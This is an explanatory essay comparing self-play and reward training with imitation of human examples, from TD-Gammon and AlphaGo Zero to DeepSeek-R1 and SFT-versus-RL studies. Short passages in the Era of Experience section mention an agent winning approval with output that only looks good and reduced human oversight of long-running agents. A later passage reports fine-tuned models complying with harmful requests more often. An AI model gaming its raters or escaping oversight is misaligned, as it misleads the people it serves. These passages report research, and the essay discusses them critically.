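Backgammon players roll dice and race their pieces round a track. A player can hit a lone enemy piece and send it back to the start, or build a wall that blocks the other side. The dice make it impractical to search far ahead. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so every turn has several hundred possible outcomes, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A good program therefore has to judge positions well with little search.

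In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) trained small neural networks to play backgammon. Each network took the number of pieces at each place on the board and estimated White's chance of winning. To choose a move, the software tried every legal one and picked the one that led to the highest estimate for White's turn, or the lowest for Black's. Temporal-difference learning corrected the estimates after each move.

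Tesauro did not expect much from self-play. Decent players finish a game in 50 to 60 moves, but two networks playing at random can take several thousand, with a single reward at the end. A network could also settle on a bad strategy that works against itself.

For comparison, he trained identical networks on more than 15,000 positions in which a human expert had picked the best move. Training raised the network's score for the expert's move above its scores for the other legal moves. Each network then played 10,000 games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program. The table shows results for the best network of each kind, with rough figures for people.

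| Player | Share of games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|
| Untrained network | about 1% |
| Human beginner | about 40% |
| Network trained on an expert's moves | 59.4% |
| Decent intermediate human player | about 60% |
| Self-taught network | 66.2% |
| Larger self-taught network with hand-crafted features | 73% |
| Human expert | about 75% |

The self-taught network also won 55% of 10,000 games against the expert-trained one, a margin far too large to be luck. But when Tesauro tested both kinds of network on 500 positions, the expert-trained ones chose the expert's move more often.

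The best self-taught network trained on about 200,000 games, or some 10 million positions at 50 moves a game, while the expert-trained network trained on only 15,000 positions. The tests left out the last phase of the game. Once the two sides had passed each other and only a race remained, Gammontool's algorithm moved for both players, so the self-taught network's weak racing play did not hurt its results.

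Self-play had no advantage in simple endgames. When both sides are only taking pieces off the board, a computer can calculate the best move exactly. In these positions, self-taught networks eventually matched networks trained on about 1,700 expert positions but did not pass them. In longer races they stayed slightly behind, though the test measured agreement with the expert, which favoured the networks trained on the expert's choices. An expert rarely goes wrong in such positions, so self-play had little to improve on.

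For the last self-taught network in the table, described in the conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro added input features he had designed for Neurogammon, his earlier program, which encoded expert ideas such as the strength of a blockade. The win rate against Gammontool rose to 73%. The network also had twice as many hidden units (the internal nodes between input and output) and trained on over 300,000 games, so the features may not explain the whole gain. But the self-taught network without them had only matched Neurogammon, and the new one beat it in nearly 60% of games. Human advice about what to look at was still useful, even though self-play had proved a better source of moves.

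This network became TD-Gammon. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reported its results against some of the world's best players:

| Version | Games | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | lost by 13 points |
| 2.0 | 38 | lost by 7 points |
| 2.1 | 40 | lost by 1 point |

The later versions had more training and also looked a little further ahead when choosing a move, so self-play was not the only improvement.

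### How AlphaGo Zero made its own examples

In Go, two players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the game from self-play alone. Its network learns to copy the moves that a search selects, because the search plays better than the network alone. This differs from the update rule in the earlier sections, which would directly reinforce the winning side's moves.

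The network takes in a position and produces a probability p for each move and a value v, its forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, the software runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations 1,600 times. Each exploration follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, asks the network for its value there, and adds that value to the record of every move on the way. At each step it follows the move with the highest

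Q + c · p · √N_total / (1 + N)

where Q is the average value found so far after that move, N is how often the search has tried the move, N_total is how often it has tried all the moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network likes but the search has hardly tried.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. After 100 explorations, the search has tried A 80 times with an average value of 0.1, and B five times with an average of 0.3. With c = 1, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.17 for A and 0.3 + 0.1 × 10/6 = 0.47 for B, so the next exploration tries B. If B's average stays high, it might receive 1,200 of the 1,600 explorations. The search then assigns B a probability of 75%.

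After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the actual result, +1 or −1, and π(a) is the search's probability for move a. (A further small term discourages large parameters.) The first part improves the forecast of the winner. The second is imitation, with the search as the demonstrator, and it pulls the network's 10% for move B towards 75%. Next time, the search starts from a better guess and can look further in the same number of explorations, so it produces better moves to copy.

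This resembles DAgger, in which an expert supplies the right action for situations that the agent has reached. Here the "expert" is the agent's own network with more time to calculate, so it improves along with the agent. The final results of the games tie the forecasts, and the search that uses them, to winning.

Silver and colleagues also had to keep the games varied. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chose moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had tried them, and after that it chose the most-tried move. It also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search. A new version of the network generated the training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far.

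### What the Go matches compared

The first run took three days and 4.9 million games. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. The second network played better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. The second network remained better at predicting human professionals' moves. It matched the human move on 60.4% of positions in a test drawn from the collection it had trained on, a record at the time.

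The comparison with the twin is fair in one respect, because both players had the same kind of network and searched before moving. But the twin only copied people and never went on to improve by self-play, so the comparison does not show whether human games are a bad starting point for self-play.

The more famous result was AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Lee had learned from human games before playing itself, but it also differed from AlphaGo Zero in other ways. It used separate networks, of an older type, for choosing moves and judging positions. It also relied on hand-crafted features and judged positions partly by playing them out quickly to the end.

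Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games to measure how much the design mattered. They compared the resulting players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The newer type of network added over 600 points, and combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. A 1,200-point lead means winning about 999 games in 1,000. If those gains carried over to the match, the better design alone could have produced a score of 100–0. AlphaGo Lee did have more hardware, with 48 of Google's specialised chips against its opponent's four.

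AlphaGo Master is a closer test because it had the same network design, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. But its training began with human games, and it kept the hand-crafted features and quick playouts. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat it 89–11.

The best human-assisted version lost clearly, though by far less than 100–0. Even in this match, the two programs differed in three ways, and the human games, the features or the playouts could each have held Master back. The match does show that a program could play strongly without any of them.

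Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh as concluding that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. The evidence from Go for this is strong when the comparison is with systems that only copy people. The gap is much smaller, and its cause less certain, when the comparison is with a system that starts from human examples and then learns by self-play.

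### Why the self-taught agents won

Researchers have offered several explanations. The experiments above changed more than one of the relevant conditions at a time, so they support some explanations better than others.

**A teacher's mistakes do not limit the agent.** For about 30 years, backgammon experts nearly always played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by advancing one piece to an exposed point, which risked a hit in return for a quick build-up. TD-Gammon tended to move one of the pieces at the far end of the board instead. A few leading players tried this in tournaments and did well, and according to Tesauro, the old move had almost disappeared by 1995. A network trained to copy the experts of the 1980s would have learned the worse move. AlphaGo Zero discovered many of the standard corner sequences that Go professionals play, but later tended to play variations that nobody had known.

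Some of the backgammon evidence is circular. Analysts checked TD-Gammon's unusual moves by having the program play out each position thousands of times, so its own evaluations affected the results. The success of the new opening in human tournaments is more independent evidence.

**The agent practises in the situations that its own play creates.** Tesauro noticed a problem related to compounding errors in his expert-trained networks. They copied a patient, blocking style that often led to complicated positions they could not evaluate. The self-taught networks tended to race and attack, and they learned to handle the positions that resulted. Tesauro observed this by watching the networks play and did not test it in a separate experiment, but it fits the finding that the network with more expert-like moves won fewer games.

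**The opponent is always about as strong as the agent.** An untrained backgammon network beats Gammontool in about 1% of games, so almost every game would be a predictable loss and its result would carry little information. Against a copy of itself, the network wins about half the time, so each result carries far more information. The copy improves along with the agent, so the games never become too easy. This argument is sound, but neither project measured the benefit by training the same network against a fixed opponent.

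A matched opponent can also mislead an agent. Tesauro warned that in a game without dice, two copies might keep playing the same narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that looks fine because neither copy exploits its weaknesses. Researchers had seen self-play go wrong in checkers and Go. Dice force backgammon players into new positions, and the random noise in AlphaGo Zero had a similar effect. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the swings that earlier work had led people to expect.

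**Practice is almost unlimited.** DeepMind (2017) gave this as a practical reason to train without human knowledge, which can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second in its first run. In the backgammon endgames, networks trained on 1,700 expert examples stopped improving once they were large enough to memorise quirks of those examples, while self-taught networks kept improving up to the largest size tested.

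Tesauro roughly estimated how many games a network should need for training. It had several thousand adjustable numbers, each of which probably needed 4 to 8 bits of precision. The result of each game supplies one bit of information, or two if it also distinguishes double-value wins, so training should take tens of thousands of games. The networks took between 50,000 and 200,000. A self-taught agent can learn from so little information per game because it can play as many games as the computer has time for.

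Data cannot be the whole explanation, though. Some games also have enormous records of human play, and training a program to imitate them still doesn't directly reward it for playing better than those people did.

**A self-taught agent is trained to win rather than to copy people.** In both projects, the network that predicted human moves better played worse. Imitation training penalizes a network as much for missing an expert's harmless habit as for missing the only move that saves the game. If two moves are equally good and the expert always plays the first, some of the training goes into learning a preference that doesn't help the network win.

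Nothing in AlphaGo Zero's training made it learn Go in the same order as people, either. Beginners soon learn about "ladders", long zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

However, a network that predicts the winner more accurately doesn't always choose better moves. Tesauro gave an example with two moves, A and B, whose true chances of winning are 84.6% and 84.0%. A network that estimates 84.2% and 84.3% would wrongly pick B, while one that estimates 71.9% and 62.1% would pick A, even though its estimates are much less accurate. His networks' estimates were typically off by about 10 percentage points, while the best move was often less than 1 point better than the alternatives. They still played well because the positions they compared were very similar, so the errors were similar too and mostly cancelled out.

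### Imitators that outplay the people they copied

An imitator can sometimes become more skilled than its teacher. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 50 million parameters on records of chess games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion games available. The models learned only to predict the next character of a record, and each saw only games by players below a certain rating.

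| Highest-rated players in the training games | Model's rating at its best |
|---|---|
| 1000 | around 1500 |
| 1300 | around 1500 |
| 1500 | no better than the players |

Two of the models therefore played better than everyone they had learned from, though their training used no reward. The ratings are indirect, since they come from 300 games per model against the chess program Stockfish, but the first model's gap is too large to be measurement error.

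This happens because of how the model picks moves. Suppose that 40% of players find the right move in some position, and the rest make six different mistakes, 10% each. A perfect imitator would reproduce these proportions and play the right move 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model which chooses moves this way can never beat the best of its teachers, because its expected score is the average of theirs. But the software can lower the *temperature*, a setting that shifts probability towards the most likely choice. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the most common move, which here is the right one. In effect, it takes a vote among the players, and the right move wins because their mistakes are split among six others.

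The vote fails if most players make the same mistake. If 60% fall for a trap, the low-temperature model makes the same mistake every time. This may be why the third model did not surpass its teachers. Players rated up to 1500 varied less in their choices than weaker players did, so there were fewer scattered errors for the vote to remove.

Lowering the temperature raised the first model's average chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position, from 37.8% to 39.95%. The gain was more than 5 points in some positions, probably those where a typical player would blunder.

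So an imitator can sometimes do better than any of its individual teachers, contrary to the usual claim that copying can at best match the expert. But the method only removes errors that the teachers do not share. In backgammon, nearly all the experts preferred the same risky opening, and a vote among them would have kept it. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that an imitator can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

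### Gaps that self-play leaves

An agent that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent who plays very differently. In April 2019, OpenAI's agent for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, beat the reigning world champions. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agent won 99.4% of its competitive games, but that one team of people beat it ten times in a row.

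If the agent had been equally likely to lose each game, ten straight losses to one team would have been almost impossible. The team had evidently found a weakness that the agent did not correct. The 99.4% figure may also overstate the agent's skill at strategy, because the agent received information such as every visible unit's health directly, while a person would have had to click on each unit to see it.

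Go programs that normally beat any human have a similar weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program that learned by self-play. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting without playing Go well. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save them. Human experts could learn the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

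The weakness has been hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried training on hand-made examples of the trick, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some defences stopped the known attack, but none withstood new attackers trained to beat them. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.

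These cases weaken the claim that an agent benefits from practising in the situations its own play creates. That practice covers the mistakes the agent tends to make and the replies its copy tends to find, but an outside opponent can play in ways that neither would choose. An agent can therefore have a superhuman average win rate and still lose to some simple plan.

### How much knowledge people built in

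AlphaGo Zero's developers described it as starting from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), pointing out that the rules of Go and tree search were built in rather than learned. The developers also chose a type of network that recognises the same pattern anywhere on the board, and programmed the software to treat a rotated or reflected position as equivalent to the original. When DeepMind moved on to chess, where rotation matters, the developers removed the rule about rotation and reflection.

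Silver and colleagues list most of these items themselves. Their main claim, that the program used no human examples and no knowledge of the game beyond its basic rules, is narrower than "blank slate" suggests. It fairly describes where the moves came from, but it leaves out the general knowledge about board games that went into the design.

Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. The fully trained program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, slightly below the 3,144 of the original 2015 AlphaGo playing with search. The 2,130-point difference understates how much search contributed, because the network had also learned by copying the search's moves.

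In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) used self-play to train a program called QZero that never looks ahead, either in training or in play. It learned to estimate the value of every move from the results of its own games. After five months on seven graphics processors, it reached 5-dan on an online Go site, a strong amateur rank. Liu and Wang put its rating at 2,000 to 2,100, close to that of the original AlphaGo's network without search (about 2,200) but about 1,000 points below AlphaGo Zero's.

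QZero shows that search is not essential for learning Go well from nothing. It doesn't settle how much search adds, because QZero used far less computing power than AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and was still improving steadily when its developers measured it. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to produce games, while QZero used one graphics processor for that. QZero's developers also supplied the rules, a list of legal moves and the board's symmetries. They added a special warm-up stage too, and training collapsed at the start in all three attempts without it.

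Marcus also argued that success in one kind of game supports conclusions only about similar tasks. Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) have two players, no luck and no hidden information, and what one side wins the other loses. He thought AlphaZero's methods might well work for other games like these, but were less likely to work the further a task was from them. Self-play has also succeeded in some games outside this group, such as backgammon, which has dice. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay by two reinforcement learning researchers that the next part discusses, also lists poker and Stratego, in which players hide information from each other. But all of these games have fixed rules and an undisputed result, and each program needed a design suited to its game.

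### The case for learning from experience outside games

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, want to extend the approach to real-world tasks. They argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong agent has already been used in training or soon will be. Human data also cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. They say that an agent trained on expert opinion 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and that only experiments could have taken it further.

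The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay to Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson", the claim that the largest advances in AI have come from general methods that use a lot of computing power rather than from building in human insight. TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero are natural examples, although both still had some human insight built in.

The essay's main example outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. But a proof checker is much like the rules of a game, since it gives fast and certain results. AlphaProof also started with human examples, so it resembles AlphaGo Master more than AlphaGo Zero.

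For less tidy tasks, Silver and Sutton propose four changes:

- Agents should learn continuously over months or years, instead of treating each conversation as a separate attempt.
- They should act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through text.
- Their rewards should come from what happens after they act, not from an expert's opinion beforehand.
- They should plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and need not reason the way people do.

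The third change matters most for the comparison with human-directed training. Suppose an agent invents a cake recipe. An expert who reads it can only guess how the cake will taste, and may reject a good idea because it looks odd. If somebody bakes the cake and reports whether they liked it, the reward depends on the result. That person is part of the world the agent acts on, and their report is a human rating of an outcome. Rating the outcome makes it harder for the agent to win approval with a recipe that only looks good.

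Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea commercially at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post from March, the company was reported to be raising about $1 billion in its first funding round, a record for a European start-up. The sum shows that investors take the argument seriously, but it isn't evidence that the argument is right.

Agents have a harder time teaching themselves outside games, where tasks rarely come with a clear score or a simulator that is easy to run. Tesauro recognized this in 1995. A computer can play backgammon without a physical board, so practice takes little effort, but a program that learns to trade shares has only one history of the market to learn from, and a robot has to deal with real motors. He suggested starting with tasks that a computer can simulate almost completely, and most of the successes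 of self-taught agents over the next two decades were of that kind.

Silver and Sutton accept that agents like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They propose building rewards for open-ended problems from measurements. For example, a user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user was unhappy with the results, the software would adjust the reward. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning from automatic measurements.

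In place of the missing simulator, they propose a *world model*, a network that learns from experience to predict what will happen after each action. A health assistant could use one to compare the likely effects of recommending a gym or a podcast before suggesting either to the user. As real results come in, training corrects the model's predictions.

The essay proposes both answers but tests neither. A world model is only as good as the experience it learned from, whereas AlphaGo Zero looked ahead using the exact rules of Go. If the model wrongly predicts that skipping sleep improves fitness, an agent that plans with it will recommend skipping sleep. The adjustable reward depends on the user noticing that something is wrong, which is easier with a bad cake than with advice whose harm appears years later. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people set each other poor targets too, and that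 there is no guarantee of getting the reward right. They also expect people to have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

Time is another limit. If one attempt at improving a user's sleep takes a week, AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games would correspond to about 94,000 years of attempts with a single user. An assistant with a million users could collect that many attempts in five weeks, so popular software may get enough experience. But the assistant would still have to wait a week to learn whether any change had worked, and users differ in ways that Go boards do not. Trials of a new drug take years and involve real patients, so it would be unacceptable to run a million at once or to fail a million times early on. Silver and Sutton present this slowness as a possible safety benefit, because it would limit how fast such systems could improve.

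## Testing whether reward training beats human examples in language models

Outside games, language models allow the most direct comparison between reward training and training on human examples. Software can check answers in mathematics and programming, an attempt takes minutes instead of weeks, and researchers can train the same model both ways. But they may credit reward training with something the model had already learned from human text.

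### What a fair comparison needs

- Both methods should start from the same base model. Otherwise the better starting model may win, whatever the method.
- Both should get the same problems and similar amounts of data and computing time. If reward training makes eight attempts at each problem and imitation gets one written solution, the two models have seen the same problems but very different amounts of reasoning.
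- The test should include tasks that differ from the training tasks, because a model can do well on familiar ones by remembering answers.
- Researchers should train several times with each method, since two runs of one method can end with different scores.
- They should also test what the model could do before, in case the new skill has damaged old ones.

Few studies meet all of these conditions. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, trained a robot arm on four tabletop tasks. With one of their two base models, imitation alone succeeded in 40% of real-world trials, compared with 64% for imitation followed by reward training in simulation. The gap is large, but it comes from one trained model per method, tested in two sessions. The published margins, under four points, cover only variation between sessions, not how much the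 score would vary if the robot were trained again. The reward-trained robot also had extra practice in simulation, so the data were not matched.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the best-known language model trained by reward without prior imitation. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described it in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. They skipped the imitation stage because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

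For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers, and GRPO compared their scores. A program scored each answer, giving equal weight to whether the result was correct and whether the reasoning and the result were between the right markers. Each update used 32 questions, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers over the full run of 10,400 updates.

The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. The answers grew much longer during training. The model checked its work more and tried alternative approaches, and it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often in its reasoning. Some of the extra length may come from GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers.

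R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training had not covered. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and first trained it on demonstrations in a conversational style. It also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

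| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General replies (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after the first imitation stage | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 after reward training on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 after the second imitation stage | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 as released | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The demonstrations helped most with the qualities R1-Zero lacked. The released R1 scored only about two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored lower on GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics competition (78.8% against 88.1%).

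In the second row of the table, imitation alone raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of R1-Zero's gain. The *Nature* paper reports thousands of demonstrations, although other accounts give more than 100,000. Either way, imitation needed far fewer examples than the millions of attempts in R1-Zero's training, but most of the demonstrations came from R1-Zero itself.

Guo and colleagues say that R1-Zero outperforms models trained in the conventional way on human demonstrations. However, they did not also train the same base model on human solutions to the same questions. Their experiment shows how well reward training can work without a demonstration stage, but not how well good human demonstrations would have worked.

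The model had also been trained on human examples earlier. In an appendix to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek explains that the base model's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages held many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this is why the base model could already produce plausible solutions, so that reward training could pick out and strengthen the good ones.

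### Whether the skill carries over to new tasks

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation, and reinforcement learning (RL). Their paper's title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became a slogan. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with each method, using the same starting point and equal computing time.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt gave these new values. The other was to follow directions through city streets. Training used compass directions, while the test used "left" and "right". Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw, with red cards in place of black ones and routes in cities other than New York.

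| Test | Before | After reward training | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, left and right | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation in images, left and right | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card game in images, red cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation in images, other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

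(The rows for left and right count single steps, not whole routes.)

Every score rose after reward training and fell after imitation. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model trained by imitation kept giving compass directions regardless of the instructions in the prompt.

The experiment has limits, though. During reward training, the model received feedback from a program on what was wrong with its answer and could try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed ten rounds of checking, the score on the card game with new values rose by 6 points, but with a single round it rose by only half a point. Reward training also had to start from a model that had already been trained by imitation. Without that step, every run on the card game failed because the base model's output was so rambling that the program could not find an answer to score. But when a model had imitated for too long,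 reward training could not restore its ability to follow a new rule.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the imitator's failure to its training prompts. If every prompt says that a jack counts as 10, the model can ignore that sentence and still answer correctly. Varying the instructions during training removed most of the problem. Adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations also helped the imitator with harder problems, and with both changes it matched or beat the reward-trained model in the paper's tests. Chu and colleagues had therefore found a real weakness in imitation from narrow examples, but better examples can largely fix it.

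A second correction is that stopping training early can hide gains in other subjects. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 long mathematics solutions written by a larger model. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern: the model was better at mathematics but had improved little or not at all elsewhere. They then continued for eight passes. On several other subjects, scores fell at first, recovered, and ended above the base model's. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems and from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA Diamond.

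For the same number of updates, the model also learned more from repeating a small set of examples than from seeing a larger set once. Eight passes through 2,560 solutions gave 61.7% on AIME, compared with 48.0% for one pass through all 20,000. The quality of the examples also mattered, and training on poorer solutions lowered the programming score to 20.4%. Smaller models gained little even from good examples and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its benefits. Ren and colleagues had no reward-trained model for comparison, so their results show that imitation can carry over to new subjects, but not that it does so as well as reward training.

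In November, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reward training with imitation in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other tasks. Reward training raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation with one correct solution per problem did worse. But the model had made eight attempts at each problem during reward training, so Hou and colleagues increased the imitation data in steps. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the model had found during reward training, imitation came close to matching reward training. With about 138,000 attempts, including the wrong ones, it did as well or better.

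An attempt with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps for a model to copy. The larger sets also included more of the rarely used solution methods, which Hou and colleagues think helped on new tasks.

This is a good result for imitation as a training method, but less so for human examples, because no person wrote the solutions. The best set took 90% of its examples from the reward-trained model and 10% from a stronger model, so somebody had to do the reward training first. The "general reasoning" average also partly measures whether the grading program can find a model's answer. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, about what guessing would give, and one of the models trained by imitation scored 1.1%. A model can hardly do that much worse than guessing unless the program often fails to find its answer. Some of reward training's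 lead on the smaller data sets may therefore have come from giving answers in a form the program could read.

Studies of practical tasks still often favour reward training. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that it consistently beat imitation in translating legal texts, and cites an 8-point advantage on unfamiliar medical questions. But for small models, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that copying a stronger model can beat reward training on reasoning.

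Software bugs have also distorted comparisons between ways of combining the two methods. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study of newer methods that had appeared to beat the usual order of imitation followed by reward. Some of the gains came from bugs in the training software, and after the researchers fixed the bugs, the usual order did best.

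### What each method makes a model forget

Learning a new task can damage a model's older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting the two methods cause. A model can always forget less by learning less, so they trained dozens of versions with each method and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. The tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use for a 3-billion-parameter language model, and picking up a can for a robot model.

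Reward training improved the new skill while hardly changing scores on unrelated tests. Imitation also improved the new skill but weakened old ones, most sharply mathematics.

Their explanation is that reward training changes the model's behaviour less. Suppose the new task is to look at a handwritten digit and, if it is even, name any even digit. Shown a 4, the old model answers "4" half the time, "8" 29% of the time, "0" 1% of the time, and an odd digit the remaining 20%. Reward training only has to remove the odd answers. If it spreads their 20% over the even answers in proportion to how often the old model gave each one, the KL divergence from the old model is log(1/0.8), or 0.22. Demonstrations might instead label every even digit "0". A model that learns to copy them also earns full marks, but its divergence is log(1/0.01), or 4.6.

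Shenfeld and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a small network, and divergence from the old model accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. (They measured divergence in the opposite direction from the example, and that direction predicted forgetting slightly better.) In the language models, divergence accounted for 71%.

They then worked out which labels for the digits would solve the task while staying as close as possible to the old model. A network trained on those labels forgot even less than the reward-trained one. Training a network to imitate the outputs of a reward-trained network gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reward training. So whether the training uses a reward seems to matter less than whether its examples resemble what the model would already have written. This fits the finding by Hou and colleagues that demonstrations from a closely related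 model worked better than those from a stronger, unrelated one.

Another group had suggested that reward training causes less forgetting because it penalises wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with a method that learns only from the model's own correct answers. It preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while a method that combined fixed examples with penalties caused about as much forgetting as imitation. This is fairly strong evidence against the penalty explanation, though it comes from one task.

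All of these models were small, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether the pattern holds for the largest ones. Their language model had also already been trained to follow instructions, and Ren and colleagues warn that the effects of such earlier training make results harder to interpret.

Ren and colleagues also found that after learning to imitate long mathematics solutions, their models complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after writing a justification such as "for educational purposes". Tests of knowledge would miss this problem. The increase was much smaller when they removed the long reasoning from the same solutions. They did not test whether reward training has the same effect.

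### What pass@k measures

An AIME score such as R1-Zero's 77.9% is an average over single attempts. It can rise because a model has learned to solve new problems, or because it now reliably solves problems that it used to solve only occasionally. To separate the two, researchers measure *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

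pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test, while a trained model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 80% |
| 32 | 80.6% | 80% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 80% |

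The curves cross at 32 attempts. Someone who wants a single answer should use the trained model, which is 16 times as likely to be right. Someone with a program that can check answers could run the base model 100 times, keep an answer that passes and solve nearly everything. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes this point about software that searches through many attempts: it gains most from problems that a model solves rarely, so losing them makes the model less useful for search even if its average improves. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is reward training with checkable rewards.)

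### The case that reward training only makes existing ability reliable

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this crossover in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with reward-trained versions. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On a set of problems called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version at 128 attempts. Two trained models with especially good AIME scores led their base models by nearly 30 points at one attempt but fell behind with more attempts.

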